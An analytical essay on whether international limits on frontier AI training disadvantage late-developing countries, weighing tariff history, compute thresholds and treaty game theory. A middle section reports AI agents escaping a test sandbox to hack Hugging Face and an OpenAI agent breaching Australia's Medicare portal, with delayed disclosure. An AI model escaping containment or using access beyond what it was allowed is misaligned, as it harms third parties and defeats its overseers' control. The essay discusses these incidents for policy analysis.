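# Replies to the charge that frontier AI safety limits pull up the ladder on late-developing countries

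## The charge that frontier AI limits hold late developers down

Since 2023, governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed international limits on the most capable AI systems, arguing that such systems could do harm on a very large scale. Nearly all the developers these limits would govern are in the United States and China. Critics, many of them writing from Africa and Asia, object that the limits would arrive just after a handful of companies and states had profited from having none. The ladder-pulling charge is that incumbents, the companies and states that already train frontier AI, are imposing on late developers a rule that incumbents did not face during their own rise. Late developers are countries that have no frontier AI developer and are still building their industrial and technical base.

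### From British tariffs to AI

The ladder metaphor comes from a dispute about tariffs. The German economist Friedrich List saw British ministers urging the Continent to open its markets when British factories had no equal. He argued in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) that free competition between two nations benefits both only if they are at nearly the same level of industry, and that a nation that has fallen behind must first build up its own strength. He described a man who reaches the top and kicks the ladder away "in order to deprive others of the means of climbing up after him", as quoted by Natal in *Kicking Away The Ladder (Part 1)*.

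The same book has a scene that illustrates the late developer's position more exactly than the ladder metaphor does. George Canning, the British foreign secretary, went to Paris to persuade the French prime minister, Villèle, to follow Britain in admitting more foreign goods. As List tells it, Villèle answered that the policy suited England because English industry was so far ahead, but that French manufacturers still needed protection. He said France would follow Canning's example once foreign competition did them more good than restriction. Villèle was asking for time rather than a permanent exemption.

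Ha-Joon Chang, an economist then at Cambridge, extended List's complaint to almost all of today's rich countries. Chang (2002), in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, argued that they protected or subsidised their young industries, Britain until about 1860 and the United States up to the Second World War, and then pressed poorer countries to do without such help. Patents are probably his clearest example. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907. The Netherlands repealed its own in 1869, because it saw patents as monopolies that politicians create, and did not have a patent law again until 1912. Firms in both countries could copy foreign inventions freely. Rich countries now recommend strong patent laws to developing countries, among the policies they say bring growth.

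The economic historian Irwin (2004), in his review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, objected that Chang had mistaken correlation for causation. The United States had high literacy, widespread land ownership, stable government and a large internal market, and may have grown rich in spite of its tariffs. Chang also looked only at countries that succeeded, and did not check whether countries that failed had protected their industries even more. Irwin added that developing countries were freer than Chang allowed, since Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets governments protect selected industries to promote development. Both objections also apply to the charge about AI. To be sound, the charge must show that the absence of a rule helped incumbents rise, and that the new rule, rather than poverty or choice, would stop everyone else from doing so.

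### What exactly would a limit restrict?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. The UK government's 2023 definition, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the frontier moves as models improve, and a frontier system in 2026 will be ordinary some years later.

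A training limit caps, licenses or forbids the training of AI above some level, regardless of who trains it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for instance, proposes a treaty that places requirements on development above a set amount of computation. Hardly any late developers are near such a level, so a training limit takes nothing from nearly all of them this year, but they lose the chance to do in 2035 what OpenAI did in 2023. An incumbent loses its next model but keeps its existing ones unless the rule is retroactive.

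An access limit is a rule or company decision on who may use an existing AI system or buy the means to build one. TRT World's *Dominance to dependence* describes the American version, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China and shares the best technology mainly with "trusted allies". The harm is immediate and falls on people who never meant to train a model. The Indian Express' *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset*, by a fellow of India's Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre, reports that in mid-2026 Washington directed Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend its frontier models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The ladder-pulling charge fits access limits best, because the holder gives up some sales but keeps the system. Access limits also have a close historical parallel. Prospect's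 *Free trade fallacy* quotes Chang's phrase "the poachers turned gamekeepers" for rich countries that, once ahead, came to block the outflow of skilled workers and technologies.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps of a computer). The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. How much a threshold hurts a late developer depends on what the rule requires above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. A duty to report a training run does not stop anyone from carrying it out. A licence requirement could, because somebody has to grant the licence, and a ban would. A fixed threshold also disadvantages latecomers because it does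 not rise as the frontier advances. A country that first reaches 10^26 FLOP ten years after the leaders would fall under a frontier rule despite being far behind the frontier.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the charge has four premises.

1. Incumbents rose without the rule.
2. The rule closes that path to others.
3. The rule-makers gain from it.
4. The danger that the rule-makers cite does not justify the asymmetry between those who rose in time and those who did not.

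It is close to plain fact that incumbents rose without the rule. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies the first working threshold as the one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT and GPT-4 by then. President Trump later revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier state bill with its own threshold. Irwin's point about causes applies little to this history, because the incumbents got where they are through ever larger training runs, and a low enough cap on such runs would have stopped them.

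It is much less clear whether a rule would keep other countries from building frontier models, because the cost may already do so. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* puts the cost of developing a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that the opportunity within their reach is to adopt AI. The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) counts nearly 190 countries outside the frontier race and expects most of them never to build a frontier model.

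The critic can reply that a given amount of computation tends to get cheaper over the years, while a treaty stays the same until its parties agree to change it. So the premise is about the future, and it holds for some countries far more than for others. India or Saudi Arabia could plausibly want a frontier training run within the life of a treaty, but Fiji could not.

Some people outside the Global South also argue that restriction helps those already in front. US Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (quoted in Uribe Terán 2025, *The AI Race*). But Vance was speaking for the country with the most incumbents, and against regulation generally, so his support is of limited use to a late developer.

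### The case as its holders make it

Writers who make this charge usually begin with the concentration of AI resources. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes four asymmetries between developing countries and the leaders: chips and data centres, capital and models, the spillover of one country's regulations onto others, and influence within multilateral bodies. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The United States has more than 4,400 data centres by one count, and all of Africa has about 260. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, according to Stanford AI Index figures in the Hindi Zee News report *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*.

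South Africa's Mail & Guardian's *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) puts Africa and Latin America's combined share of the world's computing capacity at under 3%. It likens the result to colonial trade because data leaves the periphery, and firms in the technological centres refine it and sell it back as software. Amitabh Kant, who used to run NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, made a similar complaint at India's AI summit in February 2026. According to Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026), he said that India supplies nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine their language models, and that those models could be sold back at high prices. The article gives no basis for his figure.

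Safety rules did not produce this concentration, since they hardly existed while it formed. But a limit that stops further training tends to preserve the distribution in place when it takes effect, and the current one is extremely lopsided. This is the best available support for the premise that the rule-makers gain.

A separate worry concerns the older ladder that East Asian countries climbed by exporting. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) takes South Korea as its model. Korean income per head rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. The country achieved this by selling simple goods made with cheap labour, then using the profits and skills to move into electronics and heavy industries such as steel and shipbuilding.

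AI threatens that sequence at several points. Software can take over call-centre and data-entry work before African countries have built the industries they are counting on. Kenya alone hopes for a million such jobs in five years. Automated factories need more capital than a poor country can raise, which cancels the advantage of low wages. When export industries employ fewer people, fewer workers learn skills from them. AI Frontiers cites a forecast that Bangladesh could lose up to 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, though it concedes that there is no concrete evidence from manufacturing yet.

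If AI-driven automation is closing the export route to development, AI capability becomes the obvious substitute, and a limit on it hurts late developers more. But a rule that slowed frontier AI might also slow that automation. Forecasts also differ. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report treats AI as a chance for developing countries to catch up, according to People's Daily's *AI有望成为发展中国家的“追赶加速器”* (2026). The lost-exports argument therefore suggests that limits could matter more to late developers, but it doesn't show that limits make matters worse.

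The remaining complaint is about who writes the rules. Mail & Guardian argues that Western and Chinese bodies write standards that protect their own industrial strengths, and that late developers must adopt them to keep their access to markets. *西方敘事下 南南合作是全球南方訴求實現機制* (2026), a Chinese journal article reprinted by Hong Kong's HK01, makes the point about the EU's AI Act. It says firms must meet the Act's risk rules to enter the European market, and that those in the Global South often lack the staff and money to comply. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* finds a similar bias in the agenda of the international AI summits. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, "safety" had come to mean severe risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, while countries of the Global South wanted innovation and inclusion discussed.

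Much of this concerns rules on the use and sale of AI, not limits on training. A small exporter in Nairobi that struggles with European paperwork would not be affected by a cap on training runs at 10^26 FLOP. The complaint about authorship does apply to training limits in one respect, because whoever defines the danger also decides whether it justifies the asymmetry. The Chinese contributions also need careful reading. The HK01 article presents China as representing a Global South held back by American alliances, but China trains frontier AI and is an incumbent in any treaty on it.

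### Motive and effect

List and Chang both make claims about motive. The man in List's metaphor kicks the ladder away *in order to* keep others down, and Chang writes that rich countries "are trying to" do so. The Takshashila fellow in The Indian Express makes a similar claim about AI, saying that frontier companies promoted the comparison with weapons proliferation to gain market share and shape regulation.

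The evidence on motive is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds that some people who talk of a race with China sincerely believe in it, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. Lobbying for looser regulation is evidence against a plan to entrench incumbents through strict regulation. Some incumbents do say openly that they want to stay ahead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to pace AI development and also wants the United States and other democracies to keep their lead over China. That is a stated wish to hold back a rival, but the rival, China, is also an incumbent.

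The claim about effect is that limits hold late developers down whatever anyone intends. Of the two claims, it is the only one that defenders have to answer. A well-meant rule can shut a country out as thoroughly as a cynical one, and proof of bad intentions would not show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true warning. Villèle argued from effect when he replied to Canning that the policy suited England and would hurt France. He did not accuse Canning of insincerity, though List later did.

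One can also accept the worry about effect and still want limits. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, by the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, warns that rules shaped by the largest powers and companies would reproduce existing inequalities. He still calls for mandatory incident reporting, common safety tests and emergency powers to suspend a system, with a formal voice for countries that host no frontier laboratory. The motive behind a limit is legitimately relevant only as evidence about future conduct, since a late developer has reason to ask whether a state that enjoys its lead will ever agree to lift the limit.

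### Where the five replies aim

Defenders of limits make five replies, and they do not all deny the same thing.

- A catastrophe would reach countries that built nothing. This goes against the premise that the danger fails to justify the asymmetry, since late developers are among the people whom the rule protects.
- Limits at the frontier bind the leaders first. If so, the rule-makers pay before anyone else does, and the premise that they gain is in trouble.
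- Incumbents can share capabilities without sharing frontier training. This is aimed at the closed path: a country might get the growth it wants from AI without ever training a frontier model.
- Nearly every state joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids the weapons to all other parties. The reply grants the asymmetry and argues that a grave enough danger can justify one.
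- A ban can bind every state alike. It closes the path completely, for incumbents too, and so denies that the rule-makers gain and removes the formal asymmetry that the danger was supposed to justify.

None of the five disputes that incumbents rose without the rule. Defenders of AI limits cannot tell their critics that they have the history wrong, as Irwin told Chang, so they have to challenge the other premises.

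## First reply: a catastrophe would reach countries that built nothing

An engineered disease spreads wherever people travel, and a cyberattack can reach any machine with a connection. If an AI system escapes its developers' control in California, the damage may not stop at the border. Defenders of limits conclude that a limit also protects late developers, perhaps most of all, because their hospitals, networks and budgets are less able to absorb a shock. This shared-exposure argument disputes the last premise of the ladder-pulling charge, that the danger does not justify the asymmetry.

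### How far its holders take it

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for this reply in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expect such systems within five to ten years. They describe six harms to the Global South: lost export income, deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, manipulation, cultural subordination, and mass death from misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Their discussion of war includes attacks on critical infrastructure and new biological weapons.

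For each harm, Abungu and colleagues look for a weakness that would make it worse in poorer countries. For instance, they think AI weapons could reach a country at war from abroad, much as the forces fighting in Sudan have allegedly received arms, including drones, from Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Such a country could then suffer from AI weapons it did not build.

Abungu and colleagues also argue that a government cannot simply opt out. It could block a foreign AI service, but users would get round the block with virtual private networks, as some people in China do. It could try to slow the service down, but the data centres might be abroad, and it would struggle to know which ones to target. They knew of no regulator in the Global South that had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society. So they want these countries to exert influence while developers are still building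 the systems. Their recommendations include expert study groups, national policies on highly capable AI, and coalitions that press the leading companies and Western governments, but not a training limit.

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) makes a similar argument about weak defences. Its best example is Costa Rica, where criminals used ransomware, software that locks computers until the owner pays, against more than 20 government agencies in 2022. The government declared a national emergency, and the attack cost about 2.4% of a year's GDP. The paper concludes that developing countries should invest in AI safety and security, because people adopt technology they trust. Wiaterek and Perlo's companion paper, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (2025), calls the choice between safety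 and innovation a "false dichotomy". That may well be right about trained staff and secure payment systems, but a cap on training AI models is a different measure, and it could disadvantage a country even if safety spending pays for itself.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning, does call for limits. On September 23, 2026, he told the UN Security Council that it faced a threat that none of its members "can contain alone". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked states to agree that nobody, whether a company or a government, may build AI capable of large-scale harm. Developers would have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe to train, and governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines and nuclear energy. The day before the speech, South Africa and Turkey had joined 18 other countries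 in a statement that frontier models pose serious risks "if not appropriately managed", according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026).

The full reply therefore combines a claim about exposure, from Abungu, Wiaterek and their co-authors, with a limit from Bengio. Anyone who cites the CIGI paper in support of a training cap is adding a step that is not in the paper. Bengio's version also comes with a condition that critics will like, because he names the concentration of power as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A limit that left frontier AI permanently in the hands of two countries would reduce the threats of misuse and loss of control but probably make the concentration of power worse.

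The claim that a catastrophe would reach everyone is also in some tension with the claim that poor countries would suffer more. Human extinction would make strong and weak defences equally useless, so the second claim applies only to catastrophes that leave survivors. Even then, poor countries may not always suffer more. A clinic that keeps its records on paper, for example, has little for a hacker to lock. But Kenya is probably more exposed than its income suggests, because a great many people rely on a single target, the mobile payment service M-PESA, which Wiaterek and colleagues credit with transforming the country's economy.

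### Harm that has already travelled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates most of the intrusion to between July 10 and July 13. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI realized on July 20 that they were its own and disclosed this publicly the next day. In a July 28 update to that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

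Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had requested it and asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. The victim, Hugging Face, found the attack first, which is better corroboration.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this attack crossed more clearly between companies than between countries. The Australian case did cross a national border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026. All dates are in Australian time.

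- June 19: an internal OpenAI agent, with a task about medical spending, breaks into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieves public and non-public data.
- August 12: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of past training and test runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
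- September 11: the agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15: they confirm that the weakness is real.
- September 19: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it, nine days after the email.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on September 23 and said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He dated the breach to June 18, which was still the date in New York when it happened.

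Australia had not trained, bought or tested the agent. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, so no rule about which AI products Australians may buy would have kept it out. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but it learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI wrote to it 83 days later. This is good evidence for the first half of the shared-exposure argument, that a state with no part in a frontier system can still be affected by it and may depend on the developer to find out.

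The two incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Nobody died in either case, and the known losses were some private data, some program files and a lot of staff time. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the agents' persistence suggests how a worse incident might begin. But inferring a risk of mass death from a breached statistics portal requires assumptions about what later systems will be able to do that the two incidents do not justify.

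These cases also do not show that poor countries suffer more, since the victims were a well-funded technology company and a rich state. A reasonable guess is that a health ministry with two security staff would have coped worse than Services Australia. Costa Rica's losses support this guess, though the attackers there were human criminals.

The incidents are also weak support for a limit that applies only to future training. OpenAI had already trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not a secret prototype. A cap on the next generation would not have affected those agents. A duty to contain models during tests and report escapes promptly would have helped more.

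### What a country gains by joining

Even if the danger is real and crosses borders, it doesn't follow that every country should accept the same limit. An example with invented numbers helps show why.

If an AI catastrophe would cost a country 50 years of national income, and a worldwide limit on frontier training lowers the probability of that catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the country's expected gain from the limit is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 years of income. If complying costs it 0.1 years of income in forgone projects, its net expected gain is 0.4 years, so it should want the worldwide limit, including its own obligations under it.

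Now suppose that only the country restrains itself. Because it has no frontier developer, its restraint lowers the probability by only 0.01 of a percentage point. The gain is 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 years of income, or less than two days' worth, and the cost is still 0.1, so the country loses 0.095 years overall. If the 0.5 already includes this small contribution, the four possible outcomes are as follows.

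| Net gain to the country, in years of income | Others accept the limit | Others do not |
|---|---|---|
| The country accepts it | 0.4 | −0.095 |
| The country stays out | 0.495 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the country does slightly better by staying out. This is the usual free-rider problem. It disappears if the whole arrangement depends on the country joining, because the country then chooses between 0.4 and 0. With these numbers, joining is still the better choice if there is at least about a one-in-five chance that the limit would collapse without the country.

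A limit could collapse because one distant country refused to join, even if that country had no laboratories of its own. A foreign company might move its training there, much as shipowners register vessels in states with easy rules, and the leading states might refuse to stop while that remained possible. A promise not to host unlicensed frontier training would prevent such a move, and most late developers would give up far less by making it than by promising never to build anything of their own.

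If one incumbent state's training accounts for half of the percentage point, stopping would gain that state 0.25 years of income. Each of 190 other countries would gain the same, for a total of 47.5 country-years among them. If stopping cost the state a full year of income, it would refuse to stop alone, for the same reason as the distant country, even though the risk it imposes on everyone else is nearly fifty times as large as that cost. This shared exposure gives the rest of the world a strong claim against that state.

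The distant country also imposes a small risk. Removing its 0.01 of a point is worth 0.005 years to each of the 190 others, or 0.95 country-years in total, while the country itself loses 0.1. So the world gains from including it. But nearly all of that gain goes to other people, most of them richer, and it is hard to see why a poor country should accept that loss without getting something in return.

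Shared exposure to a catastrophe supports binding any country near the threshold of dangerous training. A country far from that threshold can come under the obligation in two ways. Other countries may bind themselves in return, or compensate it, so that joining leaves it better off. Or it may approach the threshold, so that its own training becomes a serious risk to others. India might be in that position in 2035, and its earlier poverty would not make its models any safer. Neither case justifies a rule that binds late developers now and leaves incumbents free to continue.

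### Poverty is killing people now

Many people in poor countries die of causes that money could prevent, and a critic can fairly say that these deaths are certain while an AI catastrophe is a conjecture. Abungu and colleagues themselves describe governments with little expertise or money and endless other priorities. The critic can ask why such a government should give up anything for a risk that may never materialise.

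The force of this objection depends largely on what a country has to give up. A cap on training runs at 10^26 FLOP takes no money from a vaccination programme this year. The objection is stronger against the recommendations of Wiaterek and colleagues, because an AI safety institute needs engineers and money that a health ministry could use.

It also has force if a limit slows down AI that would save lives. Suppose the limit blocks a frontier model that would have sped up malaria research or raised crop yields, and the delay costs the country 0.6 years of income. That loss is larger than the limit's gain of 0.5 years, so the country should refuse. Defenders can't answer this by repeating that the catastrophe would be very bad, since the 50 years already include that. They have to show that the useful applications don't need a model above the cap, or that the delay is short.

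The country bears the cost now and gets the protection later, and poor governments have good reason to value money now. If the averted catastrophe is ten years away, a government would have to discount the future at about 17% a year for the gain of 0.5 to shrink to the cost of 0.1. If it is twenty years away, about 8% is enough, and some poor governments pay more than that to borrow. So a finance minister who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s could reject the bargain without being shortsighted, but one who expects it by 2030 could hardly use discounting to justify doing so.

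### How uncertain can the risk be?

No one knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They add that most experts who warn of one do not claim that the probability is high. Their argument relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that where serious and irreversible harm is possible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention. They conclude from this principle and the right to life that states have a duty to regulate AI development.

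The precautionary principle rebuts the bad argument that governments should wait for proof, but it is less useful for choosing between policies that each carry risks. A late developer can invoke it against the limit, arguing that being shut out of the most important technology of the century would also be serious and hard to reverse. In practice, the duty would fall mainly on states with a frontier developer, since other states have little to regulate at home.

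In the illustration, the country would lose 50 years in a catastrophe and 0.1 of a year under a worldwide limit, so the limit benefits the country if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2 of a percentage point. Someone can expect a reduction that large without thinking that catastrophe is likely. The size of the reduction matters more than the level of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but expects states to cheat on any treaty might think the limit achieves almost nothing, while someone who puts it at 1% and trusts the inspectors might support the limit.

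Surveys of experts mostly measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This shows that the worry is not fringe, but it doesn't show how much a treaty would help.

Some also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion before the Council and answered that many independent experts had validated the recent behaviour of AI agents. His answer is well supported for the 2026 incidents, since Hugging Face and Services Australia each confirmed what had happened on their own systems. Those confirmations do not extend to forecasts of catastrophe, and incumbents cannot decide for everyone else who should assess such forecasts.

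### Would resilience protect poor countries better?

Rich countries could help poor ones defend themselves instead of limiting AI training. They could fund disease surveillance, secure government networks and trained staff. This aid would be useful even if no AI catastrophe ever came, because ransomware and epidemics already do great damage, and it would not block any country from developing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made roughly this argument when he told the Security Council to build domestic capacity rather than a global regulatory scheme.

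The Hugging Face attack gives the idea some support. The company detected the agents and stopped them on its own systems, with help from AI. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that co-founder Clément Delangue told the Council the company had used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. That should worry supporters of access limits, because a rule that keeps capable models away from attackers can also keep them away from a hospital's security team, which may need one at short notice.

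Limits may also fail to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of the models behind the July attack. If so, a training limit that begins in 2028 will come too late to contain those abilities, and better defences will be the only protection left.

Bengio answers that defences will not hold against much stronger systems. At a UN meeting in September 2026, covered in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said that serious AI risk needs three conditions together: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system act. Resilience addresses the environment, while a training limit addresses capability. Bengio considers cybersecurity and human monitoring necessary. But if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment,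 he thinks some systems will almost certainly get past these defences, perhaps by persuading a person to let them.

That is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, and it may be wrong. It fits some dangers better than others. When attacks are small and frequent, defenders learn from each one and a country can live with the failures, but an engineered pandemic has to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe. Poor countries also need many years to train engineers and build laboratories, and AI models have improved considerably faster than that. Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that regional bodies such as the African AI Council pool scientific talent. That would help, but most ministries would still have less protection than Services Australia had in June.

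Resilience and limits are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose resilience aid cuts the country's loss in a catastrophe from 50 years of income to 40. The worldwide limit is then worth 0.4 years instead of 0.5, still four times what it costs. Aid would have to cut the loss to 10 years before the limit was worth no more than its cost. A late developer therefore has no reason to choose between them if it can get both. If the leading states need its signature to keep the limit from breaking down, it can make the aid a condition of joining.

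## Second reply: limits at the frontier bind the leaders first

A rule that starts at the size of today's largest training runs stops only a handful of companies at first. Defenders conclude that it burdens the leaders years before it burdens any late developer, and so they dispute the premise that the rule-makers gain. The rule also eases the free-rider problem, because the countries doing the most dangerous training bind themselves first.

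### A follower catches up with the cap

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run larger than 10^26 FLOP. The leader has just finished a run of that size. A follower's largest run so far is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth as large, and the follower trains a model five times larger every year. It reaches 5 × 10^24 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two. It meets the cap after *t* years, when 5^*t* = 100:

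*t* = log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9 years

The follower would have reached 10^26 FLOP on the same day without the cap. But if the leader had also grown fivefold a year, it would have reached 10^28 by then, and the gap would still be a hundredfold. So for 2.9 years the cap does not slow the follower, while the leader forgoes a hundredfold increase. Such a cap gives a follower the time to catch up that Villèle wanted.

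After 2.9 years both countries are stuck at 10^26. The follower has caught up but can never overtake the leader, which is a real loss to a country that hoped to lead.

The time to reach the cap depends heavily on the growth rate, and a follower that only doubles the size of its training runs each year needs 6.6 years. A country that has never trained a model has no run to scale up fivefold, so the example suits India much better than Fiji.

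Slowing the leader may also slow the follower. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, argues that limits on American companies would hold back Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. The project counts this as an advantage. If the same effect cut the follower's growth from fivefold to threefold a year, the follower would still close the gap, but it would reach the cap after 4.2 years instead of 2.9.

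### What the leader keeps

The largest permitted training run is only one measure of a country's position. When the cap begins, the leader keeps the trained models, chips, engineers and paying customers it already has. Whether the cap grandfathers the leader's models, letting it keep models that others are forbidden to train, depends on where the cap is set. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow the follower to eventually train a model as large as the leader's. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the follower would reach the limit after 1.4 years and stay there, while the leader went on using a model ten times larger that nobody else could lawfully train.

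That worry is realistic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds for regulation than American laws do. A late developer should therefore first check whether the leaders' existing models exceed the threshold.

Chips are harder to equalise than models. A cap on the size of one run doesn't limit the number of runs, so a leader with enough chips could train a hundred different models at 10^26 FLOP and keep the best. It could also use its chips to serve customers. AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their computing to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they must publish. The companies would keep earning revenue while their research slowed.

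Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China. If China spent half its computing on research and an American developer matched that amount, he calculates, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much computing as China left over for running AI. Africa and Latin America have far less computing than China. A late developer that trained a model at the cap could still run very few copies, and the leader would already have most of the customers.

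A late developer could also accept an equal temporary cap and end up worse off, depending on how the parties lift it. AI Futures Project warns that chips can pile up unused during an international agreement, like "dry tinder", and allow very fast progress once it ends. Suppose the leader's computing keeps growing fivefold a year for five years under the cap. When the cap ends, the leader could start a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A follower that stopped buying chips when it reached 10^26 would then be some 3,000 times behind, up from 100 times at the start.

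The leader's engineers may also find improvements that don't need a larger training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 trained to work through a question before answering. It did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP training threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. A leader could therefore keep improving under a training cap by using more computing power for each answer.

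Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nearly every other frontier company soon copied the approach. That is somewhat encouraging for followers, because it suggests that know-how spreads faster than chips. But the companies that copied o1 already had expert staff and a lot of computing power. A university group in Accra could read about the method on the same day and still be unable to use it at the same scale.

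### Cheaper methods move the line

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Treaty proposals usually account for this by letting the parties revise the threshold. One proposal in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have them meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so, while Heim and Koessler, two researchers quoted there, want revisions as often as every couple of months. The parties would have to lower the cap to keep the most capable permitted model at the same level.

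Suppose, in the example, that methods become three times as efficient each year, so the parties cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year. The follower now meets the falling cap after 1.7 years, at about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it has the new methods, it loses nothing, because its model is as capable as the leader's original one. If the leader has kept them secret, the follower's run is equivalent to less than a sixth of the leader's original run, and the next cut will force it to train an even smaller model.

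A falling cap is thus fair to followers only if they can get the methods that justify lowering it. Meeting this condition would be awkward, because the same methods would help anyone who wanted to train a dangerous model in secret. Leaving the cap unchanged would avoid the problem for followers, but models under it would become more capable every year, so the cap would gradually stop limiting the danger.

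Computing gets cheaper as well. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those models will presumably come from the same few companies, but ordinary developers could also exceed that threshold by the early 2030s. The frontier-first argument establishes only that leaders reach the limit before followers do, and followers may still reach it later.

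A threshold set in money keeps up with the frontier better than one set in computation. After critics of SB 1047 complained that its threshold would soon cover more than the frontier, legislators added a second test, which limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. The same sum buys more computation each year, so the computation needed to meet the test rises without anyone revising it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate large companies instead of individual models, for example companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research each year. Such a rule would still cover the leaders if they switched to training smaller models.

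### Four designs compared

A cap need not stay fixed, and some limits are not caps at all.

| Design | Who meets it first | What a growing follower meets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The leader, at once | The same line, after 2.9 years in the example |
| Rising cap | The leader, at once | A higher line, later or never |
| Licence | Anyone training above the line, so the leader | An examiner who may refuse |
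| Export control | The follower, at once | The exporter's refusal, for as long as it lasts |

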